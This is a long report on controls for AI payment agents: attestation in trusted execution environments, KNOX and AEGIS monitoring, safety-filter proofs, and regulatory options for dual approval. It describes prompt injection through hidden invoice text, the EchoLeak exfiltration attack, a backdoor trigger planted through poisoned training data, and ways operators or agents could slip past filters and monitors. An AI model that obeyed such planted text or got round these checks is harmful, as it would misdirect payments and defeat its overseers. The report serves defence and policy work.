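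Other flaws let an intruder take over the program while it is running. A TEE keeps out the cloud company's administrators, but the agent still has to open invoices from strangers. If the software that reads PDF files has a flaw, a crafted invoice could run the intruder's commands inside the protected environment, and the measurements from startup would not change. NVIDIA lists vulnerable code inside the protected machine among the threats its design does not cover, along with applications that write customers' data to logs that other people may be able to read.

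A model can be harmful even when its hash is correct. An attacker might add examples to the training data that teach the model to treat any invoice containing the words "priority settlement" as already checked. The bank's staff test it on thousands of ordinary invoices, find nothing wrong and record the hash of its weights. Forough and colleagues write that such a model "will attest correctly and execute faithfully". They recommend controls outside the TEE, such as records of how the developer fine-tuned the model. A model can also be harmful without anyone intending it. If the developer trained the agent to avoid late fees above all else, it may pay invoices that the bank is disputing, and the TEE will protect that behaviour like any other.

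Sound software can also act on a false input. A thief might hide white text on the white background of an invoice to tell the agent that the supplier has changed banks. A hash proves which invoice file the agent read, but the hidden text is part of that file. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which a single malicious e-mail could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. Such an attack works through the text the agent reads, so it need not change anything the hardware measures.

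Attesting the sender's computer does not prove that the data it sends is true, because a supplier with genuine software can still send an invoice for goods it never shipped.

The evidence is even weaker when agents pass work to one another. The bank's agent might ask a logistics firm's agent whether 40 servers have arrived, and that agent might ask a warehouse database. The bank can attest the logistics agent, and the logistics agent can attest the database, but Forough and colleagues find that no current TEE natively combines these checks into a chain the bank can rely on. Even a complete chain would show which code ran at each step, but not that the original instruction was passed on unchanged. If the bank asked about all 40 servers and the logistics agent asked the database only "has the delivery arrived?", a "yes" might mean that just one crate had arrived.

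### Old data and old lists

A nonce stops an intruder from reusing old evidence, but it does not stop anyone from restoring old data. Suppose the agent keeps an encrypted list of the invoices it has paid. On Friday, a dishonest administrator at the cloud company stops the machine, replaces the list with Monday's copy and restarts the machine. He cannot read or edit the copy, but it still decrypts correctly. Because it lacks the payments made since Monday, the agent may prepare them again. The measurements still match because the program and its settings have not changed.

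This is called a rollback, and Forough and colleagues note that TEEs need additional mechanisms to resist it. The bank could use a separate machine to keep a counter that can only go up. Each time the agent saves its list, it raises the counter and stores the new number in the list. If the number in the list is 212 when the counter is at 240, the list is out of date and the agent must not use it. The execution gate's single-use serial numbers would not catch this fraud, because a new order for an old invoice gets a new number. The gate would also have to check whether the bank had already paid that invoice.

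The verifier can also be out of date. Chip makers publish revocation lists of keys and certificates that verifiers should no longer accept. Intel has pointed out that a verifier with an old copy of Intel's list will still accept false evidence that the updated list is meant to expose. A bank should therefore set a maximum age for the list, such as one day, and hold large payments if the verifier cannot replace a copy that has passed that age.

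### Who sets the reference values?

A matching measurement means little to a regulator if the company under examination chose the value it had to match. For example, an agent's supplier might promise a bank a version that cannot pay new recipients without approval. If the supplier then installs a version without this restriction and adds its hash to the list of approved versions, every check will still pass.

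NVIDIA's design lets the model's owner define which measurements qualify, and NVIDIA does not claim that it protects against a malicious system image from the model's provider. An auditor reduces this risk by rebuilding the image independently. A regulator could also keep dated copies of the list of qualifying measurements, so that a company could not add a version after an incident and claim it was approved earlier.

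According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), an agent with secret code can prove that a particular program ran, but attestation alone cannot show an outsider that the program has any desirable property. The survey describes a possible remedy in which a language model inside a TEE checks the secret code for back doors and known weaknesses and gives it a score, which the TEE ties to the code's hash. The bank could then check that its agent has the same hash without seeing the code. It would be relying on the language model's judgement instead of the supplier's word, and the model might miss a well-hidden back door.

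### Whom must the bank still trust?

Attestation reduces the number of parties the bank has to trust, but several remain:

- The chip maker has to keep its signing keys secret and describe accurately what its hardware protects.
- The verifier has to check the signature, the age of the evidence and the measurements every time. A dishonest administrator could make it approve everything, and NVIDIA's protections do not extend to that case.
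- The publisher of the software has to supply a program that does what it promises, and has to protect the computers that build it.
- The cloud company has to keep the machine running, because a TEE cannot stop it from cutting the power or blocking the network. Some products require more trust than this. The prototype in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* relies on Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys.

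Intel acknowledged in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that researchers with physical access had defeated some of its hardware protections, and repeated that such attacks are outside the scope of those protections. The machine's location therefore matters most when the company being checked owns the machine. A regulator that requires proof from an AI developer could ask for the test to take place in an independent data centre.

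### A proof that the safety filter ran

The gap between running the right software and being safe can be measured in at least one case. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a system that proves a safety filter ran. In simulated attempts at cheating, the system detected all 10 changes to the filter's code, all 100 changes to the signed evidence and all 100 changes to the response.

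The filter itself, a language model called Llama Guard 3 that classifies content as safe or unsafe, was much less reliable. It caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test, and 41% of the items it flagged were harmless. The 46% of unsafe content it missed could still come with a valid proof.

Because the filter's code is public, a dishonest operator can also test harmful text against it repeatedly until some gets through. The paper gives the example of a financial news agent that attaches a valid proof to false advice, and states that the proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

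The operator could also cheat through its private agent, which the hardware does not measure. The hardware measures the filter and the program around it, and that program then loads the agent. If a flaw in the program let the agent run commands inside the TEE, the agent could switch off the filter while the measurement stayed correct. The paper suggests letting operators load only prompts and other text that the machine cannot execute.

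### KNOX: attesting a plan and a record of actions

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, propose using attestation to show what an agent did as well as which software it ran. They designed their system for regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled environments where companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. (Their summary says that regulations require companies to use a sandbox. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes, but companies may choose whether to take part.)

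Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a spreadsheet and e-mail the summary to an auditor. KNOX handles the request as follows:

1. A planning model reads the request before the agent opens any outside file. It writes a policy manifest, which lists the expected tool calls in order, the operating-system functions those tools need, the privacy laws that apply and the conditions for stopping.
2. A different model, the executor, does the work. Only the executor reads outside content, which may contain hidden instructions.
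3. A monitor compares each tool call with the manifest before the call takes effect. The tool, its parameters and its place in the order all have to match.
4. The monitor adds each call and its verdict to a record whose entries it links by hash. The hardware signs a summary of the whole record, so a later change to any entry is detectable.

If the spreadsheet contains a hidden instruction to send the data to a thief, the executor may obey it, but the monitor blocks the e-mail because the thief's address is not in the manifest. All of this runs inside TEEs on the CPU and GPU. Several regulators can check the record independently without seeing the model's weights.

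#### A language model as judge

Comparing hashes cannot settle whether disclosing someone's data is lawful, so KNOX uses another language model as a judge for this. The monitor describes each disclosure by its sender, its recipient, the person the data is about, the type of data and the terms on which the sender shares it. For example, a hospital's agent might send a patient's lab results to an insurer so it can pay for treatment. If the recipient were a marketing company, a different legal provision would apply and the answer could change.

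The judge reads the text of the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) or HIPAA (the US law on health information) and labels the disclosure "compliant", "non-compliant" or "not applicable". The monitor blocks only disclosures labelled "non-compliant". A "not applicable" label calls for a manual check but does not block the disclosure, so the data still gets out if the judge applies that label by mistake.

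Duddu and colleagues tested the judge on 150 cases, half of which broke the rules. The agent's tools simulated 40 services, such as Gmail and Slack, and returned placeholder responses. Three different models served as executor, while the judge stayed the same.

| Executor | Unlawful disclosures blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
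| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

With Gemma, nearly one unlawful disclosure in five got past the judge. The percentages count only cases in which the executor sent protected data, so they may be based on fewer than the 75 unlawful and 75 lawful cases in the test set. The cases were also fairly clear-cut, because the lawful and unlawful versions differed only in whether the recipient was permitted and the person had consented. A dispute over whether a hospital needed to share a record would be harder to judge.

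KNOX's attestation covers the judge's weights, its instructions and the label it produced. A regulator can therefore identify the judge that produced the label and test it on cases the regulator chooses. The attestation cannot show that the label was legally correct. Duddu and colleagues suggest using several judges in future, which would help less if the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

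#### The checks that use fixed rules

In the tests, the monitor's other checks blocked every departure from the expected tool calls, every forbidden operating-system function and every action after a stop signal, and they allowed everything the manifest permitted. These results follow largely from the design, since a changed parameter always produces a different hash. They show that the program works as intended, but they do not measure how well it would resist an attacker trying to bypass it.

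The monitor cannot detect what happens inside a tool that is already running. In one test of 100 cases, it prevented only 74% of forbidden operations on its own. Adding restrictions in the operating system raised this to 100%.

The hardware attests the state of the machine at launch, but KNOX sets the operating-system restrictions later, for each request. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware's signature alone cannot confirm that the machine installed those restrictions, and they leave a fix to future work. Elsewhere they claim that a regulator can confirm afterwards that the operating system enforced the policy, which is more than this evidence can show.

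KNOX's record-keeping, fixed checks and attestation add less than 1% to the running time. This figure excludes the judge's computation and the slowdown from running the models in a TEE. Duddu and colleagues put the TEE slowdown at less than 7%, but one of the benchmarks they cite, by Wang and colleagues, showed the larger losses described earlier.

#### What KNOX still assumes

KNOX can prove that a particular planner wrote the manifest in response to a particular request, but not that the plan was right. If the planner misunderstands the request, the executor can follow the wrong plan exactly and still leave a perfect record. Duddu and colleagues assume that the planner and executor come from trustworthy public sources, so they do not consider a poisoned planner. They also exclude physical attacks on the machine and do not claim to prevent side-channel leaks, in which an observer infers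 secrets from, for example, how long a computation takes.

Exact matching suits tasks whose details are in the request. The payment agent is a harder case, because the account number is on an invoice that the planner has not read. The monitor cannot catch a wrong account number unless the manifest contains the right one, which somebody must supply from a trusted source, such as the bank's supplier list.

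Duddu and colleagues propose that regulators allow deployment only if the share of actions the monitor blocked stays below a threshold. This share is difficult to interpret because a low figure could mean that the agent behaves well, that the test contained few attacks or that the judge was lenient. With Gemma, the judge missed some unlawful disclosures, so they were not counted as blocked. Regulators would also need a set of cases with known answers.

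### AEGIS: comparing behaviour with the authorised job

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) begins with a problem on shared supercomputers. An agent that analyses genetic data runs with its user's full permissions, so it can often open files from that user's other projects. If someone hides instructions in the data, the agent can copy those files and send them out through its normal encrypted connection to a language model. It can do this with a valid login and unchanged software.

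Their system, AEGIS, checks whether the agent stays within the limits of its job:

1. Before the job starts, AEGIS receives a signed profile of what the job allows. The profile covers files, network addresses, tools, running time and sharing with other agents. The user can write it, adapt a template or have a language model draft it from a description of the task.
2. A collector in the operating system records which files the agent opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts.
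3. Every second, the collector signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile.
4. If the agent has broken a limit, AEGIS can slow it down, withdraw its access to files, suspend the job or end it.

The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards, the verifier raises an alert, because this may be a covert way of moving data.

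Li and colleagues call this behavioural attestation. It differs from the remote attestation described so far because its signed evidence is about actions and comes from software on the monitored machine. The design does not use a TEE.

#### Tests of AEGIS

The four attacks in the tests used poisoned files in shared storage, a temporary folder shared with another user's job, a compromised tool, and several agents working together. On a real machine, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials. The median delay was about 500 milliseconds, because the attacks began halfway through the one-second reporting interval. The delay fell to 50 milliseconds with reports every 100 milliseconds and rose to 5 seconds with reports every 10 seconds.

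Li and colleagues also replayed the attacks in a simulation and compared AEGIS with other defences. AEGIS detected all four attacks. A strict sandbox, a system that audits file access, and one that looks for sensitive data in network traffic each detected two. A system that analysed each agent separately detected none.

This performance depends partly on an optional component that recognises known patterns of hidden instructions. AEGIS leaves it off by default, and without it the simulation missed one of the four attacks, the compromised tool. On the real machine, the limits on files and network use helped to catch that attack. Removing any one of three other specialised checks also let one attack through. A profile with only basic limits on file locations caught none of the attacks.

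AEGIS raised no alerts during 42 legitimate actions in six workflows, some of which came close to the limits. This is encouraging, but it is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 7%, even if the actions were independent. At a false alarm rate of 1%, an agent that performed 10,000 actions a day would trigger 100 false alarms a day. Three trials of each attack are also too few to estimate how often AEGIS would miss one.

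The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. Recording the agent's actions increased running time by 28.3% in stress tests that only read files. Li and colleagues treat this as a worst case, since real jobs also spend time on calculation.

#### What AEGIS still assumes

The profile limits what AEGIS can detect. If it lets the payment agent pay anyone on the supplier list, a payment to the wrong supplier on that list breaks no rule. Li and colleagues say people should review the profiles where the stakes are high, particularly when a language model has drafted them, but a reviewer who approves an overly broad profile in effect approves every action it allows.

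AEGIS also assumes that the operating system's kernel, the collector and the job scheduler are trustworthy. An intruder with full control of the machine could make the collector report normal behaviour. Remote attestation could show that the machine had loaded approved versions of the kernel and the collector, but not that those versions were free of flaws.

Finally, AEGIS detects a violation only after it has begun. In the tests on the real machine, between 50 and 519 bytes had typically left before detection. That is a tiny part of a genetic database but enough to contain a password or a bank account number. Half a second is also long enough to send an irreversible payment. A bank could use AEGIS to cut off an agent that starts copying customers' files, but it would still need the execution gate to check a payment before it is sent.

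## Should the controls be mandatory, and who should hold the keys?

A regulator could require two approvals and an attested runtime for a fixed list of actions. It could instead tell firms to control their risks and let each firm choose how, leave the matter to standards and insurers, or avoid rules about particular technologies. Each position has some support in the responses to the FSB's 2026 consultation, and most respondents have a financial interest in the outcome.

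### Four positions on a mandate

Certavixx Technologies comes closest to asking for a fixed mandate. It argues that a menu of good practices encourages firms to offset a missing control with strength elsewhere, and it wants the FSB to name a few failures that nothing can offset. Its examples include unlimited tool use, an alterable audit trail, and an untested emergency stop. It would tie dual authorisation to what a system is authorised to do. Certavixx still supports the FSB's decision not to prescribe methods in general. It submitted its own paper on how to assure such systems, so it has a stake in which approach the FSB adopts.

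The best argument for a fixed list is that an examiner can enforce it. She can check whether two people signed every transfer above 1 million euros. If the law only requires "appropriate" controls, she has to dispute the bank's own risk assessment. A fixed list also removes the temptation to drop the second approver to pay faster than competitors.

JPMorgan Chase, which could be subject to such a rule, prefers a duty proportionate to risk. In its response to the FSB, the bank says agents differ in what they can access and how much damage they can do, so a uniform set of controls would suit few of them. It would let each firm decide which actions to prohibit and which need one person's approval, dual authorisation or other controls. The bank considers human approval important for irreversible actions but warns that people cannot review everything when many agents work together.

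JPMorgan Chase also wants policymakers to expect minimum controls from the companies that sell agents to banks. It therefore opposes uniform requirements for itself but favours them for its suppliers. This position is self-interested, but it also reflects a real constraint, because a bank cannot attest a model unless the supplier offers attestation. The main weakness of a proportionate duty is that the firm that pays for the controls also judges its own risk.

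The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) represents the case for private standards. It develops AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and issues certificates after accredited outside auditors assess a firm's controls. In its response to the FSB, AIUC lists dual control as one option for consequential actions and does not ask the FSB to prescribe any certificate. It discloses that it would profit from wider use of outside assurance.

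Insurers could enforce such standards. Erik P, an individual respondent who has filed patent applications in this area, gave the FSB a proposal he had earlier sent to NIST. Its rule is "no credential, no action", and he wants NIST to publish a specification that firms would at first adopt voluntarily. He says insurers of cars, aircraft and industrial systems already make documented, verifiable controls a condition of cover. An insurer loses money when a control fails, so it has a reason to inspect the control, and it can change its terms without waiting for a new law. But it has much less reason to care about harm it doesn't cover, and a bank can choose not to buy the insurance.

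GFMA, whose members are large financial firms, argues against technology-specific rules. It says that such rigid expectations "would quickly become obsolete" and that firms should build on their existing risk management. It also worries that firms will prioritize complex, untested ways of recovering from an extreme cyber attack over proven protections such as access control and monitoring. It warns that micro-segmentation, which divides a network into many small zones, can leave gaps in protection and cause incidents that interrupt services. Attested runtimes could also interrupt services, because one missing reference value can stop a legitimate payment.

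The obsolescence argument is much stronger against attestation than against multi-party control. Asad and Grunseid showed that confidential GPUs can now work together on one model, so a detailed technical rule from 2025 would already need revision. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons, by contrast, has outlasted several generations of missiles. A legislator could reduce the problem by requiring a result, such as proving to an outsider which version of the agent acted, without naming a type of hardware.

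### Would a mandate slow urgent work?

The delay comes mainly from people, since the gate that Rhodes and Kang tested adds only milliseconds.

Stephen T, a fraud and compliance practitioner who gave the FSB his own views, would have software outside the agent enforce hard limits, such as spending caps and lists of permitted payees. People would set those limits, review exceptions and check samples of the agent's decisions. A mandate could follow this approach for urgent work such as blocking bank cards, and require two approvals only for raising a limit.

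He also wants firms to recheck an agent's credentials, authorisation and integrity at or near the moment it acts. He says these checks are light enough for payment systems because the software can store a result and reuse it briefly, but he gives no measurements. If a stored result stays valid for five minutes and the agent makes ten payments a minute, up to 50 payments could go out after the bank withdraws the agent's permission. That risk may be acceptable for small refunds, but a transfer of 5 million euros justifies a new check.

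Stephen T warns that attackers could send approvers many harmless requests until they approve by reflex, then send a fraudulent one. A mandate with a low threshold would help these attackers by making long queues of harmless requests normal.

### Can small firms afford it?

Evidence on cost is scarce, but a fixed running cost would be higher per payment for small firms. For illustration, if a gate and a verifier cost 200,000 euros a year to run, a large bank with 100,000 covered payments a year would spend 2 euros on each, while a small firm with 500 would spend 400 euros.

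Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than equipment. Certavixx Technologies points out that payment and remittance companies often lack the separate risk and audit functions that the FSB's examples assume. A company with five employees may not have two approvers who report to different bosses. Larger institutions have gaps too. Stephen T cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US banking professionals, 34% of whom named protocols for shutting down a model as the AI risk area where their institution was least prepared.

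Small firms could share a verifier or hire an outside approver for their few large payments. Exempting them entirely would be riskier, because a thief can steal 2 million euros through a small firm as easily as through a large one.

### Would it deepen dependence on a few companies?

GFMA says that some firms increasingly rely on a few AI providers and may have little power to negotiate terms. Providers' safety controls and logs often work only with their own products, so a bank that uses three providers may have to build its monitoring three times. GFMA wants authorities to treat this concentration as a problem for the whole financial system, which would also relieve its members of some responsibility for it.

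An attestation mandate would increase dependence on the few companies that make suitable chips or rent out machines containing them. If a chip maker found a serious flaw in a widely used processor and revoked its keys, every gate that relies on that processor would refuse orders, and many banks could stop paying at once. Stephen T describes a similar danger, in which several institutions' automatic defences freeze assets or cut connections together and strain settlement. A rule could reduce this risk by accepting evidence from several kinds of hardware and requiring banks to have a tested fallback.

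The market for checking the controls could also become too concentrated. AIUC warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or test methods could create "correlated false confidence", where many firms miss the same flaw while believing they are safe.

### Would firms just tick the box?

The best evidence on this comes from the children's hospital studied by Westbrook and colleagues. The hospital's policy required a second nurse to check most doses independently. A second nurse almost always signed for the check, but only 1% of those checks were independent. Checks that nurses chose to make were associated with fewer errors, which favours voluntary controls, although these nurses may have had more time.

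GFMA would judge human oversight by whether it works in practice, not whether a review step formally exists. Certavixx Technologies, which favours firmer rules, similarly criticises compliance that works on paper but fails in operation. They disagree about the remedy, but a mandate could satisfy both by requiring firms to measure how many bad orders their approvers catch.

Attestation can become a formality too. If a bank's staff add every new hash to the approved list without testing the software, the bank will pass each check but learn almost nothing from it.

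### Could firms comply with an attestation mandate now?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms for governing AI while it is in use. The ratings draw on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, mostly as of May 2026. A mechanism counts as "currently deployable" if a major provider already sells the technology it needs. "Near-term" means roughly two to three years of further work, and "requires R&D" means roughly five to ten. "Speculative" mechanisms exist only as academic concepts.

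Fifteen mechanisms are currently deployable, but the ones closest to remote attestation do less well:

| Mechanism | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation that a model ran inside a TEE | Near-term | The hardware is on sale, but none of the four providers offers this through its ordinary model service |
| A certificate linking each answer to its input, weights and TEE | Requires R&D | Researchers have designs, but no provider has a product |
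| Signed records of reasoning and tool calls | Currently deployable | Two providers sign them, but outsiders cannot verify the signatures independently |
| Proof that a safety evaluation took place as described | Requires R&D | Providers publish results but do not sign them cryptographically |

Ansari does not list multi-party approval separately. The closest entry is a gate that applies written rules to an agent's actions. The gate can include an approval step, and Ansari rates it as currently deployable.

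These ratings support different timetables for the two controls. A bank can add a second approver today. It can also attest an agent and a model that it runs on suitable rented machines. But if it uses a model through a provider's ordinary service, it cannot obtain the attestation evidence, and an immediate attestation mandate would force it to change suppliers or stop using the agent. Ansari attributes the delay to providers' product decisions and thinks they could meet a mandate that gave them two to three years.

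Ansari uses "readiness gap" for two related shortfalls. The first is that cryptographic verification is the least developed part of the field, although it holds up best against a capable but uncooperative organisation. The second is that many mechanisms already on sale work only against the ordinary threats they were built for. On this account, the field is short of controls that outsiders can audit and that also withstand a determined opponent.

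Some actors are largely out of reach:

- No mechanism is adequate against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure. Attestation in a TEE, signed tool calls and limits on the rate of requests offer partial protection, and the other 17 are inadequate.
- A skilled developer can retrain a model to remove the safeguards built into it. Controls outside the model can survive this, including an execution gate that the developer does not control.
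- Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download, on a private computer that no provider monitors.
- A national regulator has no authority over a foreign provider that does not sell into its territory.

This matters less for a bank's payments than for AI in general. A licensed bank is easy to identify, and its gate controls the money whether or not an attacker cooperates. A mandate on banks could block a forged payment order from a criminal's agent, even though it would not stop the criminal from running that agent at home.

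The ratings are one researcher's judgements, not test results. A second person rated seven of the 20 mechanisms for readiness and agreed on five. One disagreement was over signed tool calls, which the second rater placed one step lower. Nobody else checked the ratings of how well the mechanisms work against different kinds of opponent.

### Who should give the second approval?

The respondents discuss independent review in general but do not rank possible second approvers for a payment, so the entries below are reasoned judgements. They assume that one treasury manager has already approved the bank's 5-million-euro transfer.

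| Second party | Independence | Speed | Knowledge | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another employee in the treasury | Low, because both share a boss and deadlines | Minutes | Knows the supplier and the purchase | Stays with the bank |
| Another department, such as financial control | Higher, with a separate manager but the same employer | Minutes to hours | Knows the payment rules, less about the purchase | Stays with the bank |
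| The model's developer | Independent of the bank, but has a product to defend | Hours, unless automated | Knows the model, not the invoice | Depends on the contract, and the developer will probably want a low cap |
| An outside auditor | High, unless the auditor depends on the bank's fees | Hours to days | Knows how controls fail, little about one order | Depends on the contract |
| A regulator | High | Possibly days | Sees patterns across banks, little about one order | Hard to establish, because the regulator also supervises the bank |

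Another department is usually the best choice for payments. It can act within the working day, and the bank remains clearly responsible.

The other parties are more useful at different points. The developer is well placed to review changes to the model. An auditor can test the approval process each year, but an auditor who approved individual payments would later be auditing their own decisions. A regulator that approved payments would face the same conflict. Ansari draws a related lesson from aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate bodies. Without that separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

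A regulator's key makes more sense for rare decisions that affect many institutions, such as whether to restart a payment agent shared by several banks after it fails seriously. Even then, requiring every party's signature would let any one of them block the decision, a risk that Sastry and colleagues warn about. Requiring signatures from any two of the operator, an independent assessor and the regulator would avoid this.

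### Who should run the verifier?

These entries are also judgements. The verifier answers thousands of automated requests, so speed here depends more on how quickly its operator can approve a new version than on how quickly anyone can read an order.

| Operator | Independence | Speed | Knowledge | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | Enough for its own protection, too little to convince a regulator | Fast | Knows its own limits and prompts, not the supplier's code | Clear |
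| The agent's supplier | Low, because it checks its own product | Fast | Knows the code best | Depends on the contract |
| A cloud or chip company | Separate from the supplier, but vouches for its own hardware | Fast for hardware updates | Knows the machine, not the agent's job | Depends on the contract |
| A specialist outside firm | High, if it does not depend on one large customer | Slower, because it needs evidence from others | Good, if suppliers grant access | A contract can assign it |
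| A regulator or shared public body | High | Probably slowest | Needs technical staff it may lack | Hard to establish |

Ansari rates TEE attestation as structurally blocked when AI providers regulate themselves, because the companies under scrutiny would also set the standards. This rating depends on a narrow definition of self-regulation that excludes accredited laboratories and independent auditors. An industry group that set these up could run a credible verifier.

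No one party knows enough to set all the reference values. The supplier can propose values for its software, and an outside assessor can rebuild or test that software before confirming the values. The bank has to set the values for its own prompts, tools and payment limits. As AIUC stresses, a certificate for a provider's model does not show that a bank has configured its agent properly. Two people from different departments should sign each change to the combined list of values.

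A verifier run by a bank's security department may be enough for the bank's own protection. If a regulator or a customer relies on the result, an outside firm should run the verifier, or at least receive the raw evidence and be able to repeat the check.

### What would a workable rule specify?

A rule that only required dual control and attestation for high-impact AI actions would leave the important choices to the firms it was meant to bind. A rule for payments would have to settle seven points.

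It would first list the covered actions by their effects. The list might include transfers above 1 million euros, changes to a payee's account number, and changes to the agent's limits. Stephen T would also consider whether an agent can create or instruct other agents, and whether it deals with outside parties. He adds that limits must apply to every channel through which an agent can act, because agents and the criminals steering them will use the least protected channel.

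The approvers would be two people who did not prepare the order and do not report to each other. At least one would check the payee against a source the agent did not supply. An AI reviewer could block an order but would not count as an approver.

For attestation, the rule would name the components to measure. Erik P ties each permission to a fingerprint of the model, the software around it, its list of tools and its settings, and any change cancels the permission. This is safe, but a small edit could force the bank to test everything again. AIUC would allow a targeted review when the firm can show that the other parts are unchanged, which it could do with a separate hash for each component. Banks that use a provider's ordinary model service would need a transition period of perhaps three years, during which they could attest their own part of the agent and require the provider to announce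 model changes in advance.

The rule needs to set a maximum age for evidence for each class of action. It might require new evidence for every covered transfer and allow five-minute-old results for small ones. The gate would also have to check whether anyone has revoked a permission, because that can happen before the permission expires.

Emergency provisions would differ by type of action. Erik P would block financial and irreversible actions when the gate cannot verify a permission. Machinery would be unable to make dangerous movements but would keep its sensors and communications running, since a sudden full shutdown could itself cause an accident. Low-impact, reversible actions could continue briefly on the result of an earlier check. One person should be able to stop a payment agent, and Stephen T wants firms to set a time limit for completing a full shutdown and to rehearse the process.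 The shutdown would have to cancel the agent's open sessions and the credentials of any agents it had created, or payments could continue.

Records would have to show an outsider who authorised the action, what limits applied and what the agent did. Stephen T asks for records that identify the agent and the person or organisation responsible for it, reveal tampering, have synchronised timestamps and do not rely only on the supplier's word. Both parties to a payment should be able to compare their records. AIUC advises against treating a model's written reasoning as proof, because it may not match how the model reached its decision. The gate should also log refused orders, since a series of refusals may be the first sign that someone has taken over the agent.

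Finally, people who neither built nor operate the system would test it. Erik P suggests trying an old permission, a stolen one, an altered configuration and a tool that is not on the list, and cutting off the service that reports revoked permissions. The gate should refuse every attempt and, when the service is down, follow its outage rule. Human approvers will miss some bad orders, so the testers would plant bad orders among real ones and report the share that both approvers missed. If that share exceeded a maximum set in the rule, the bank would have to lower the agent's payment limit until it had improved the process and passed a new test.
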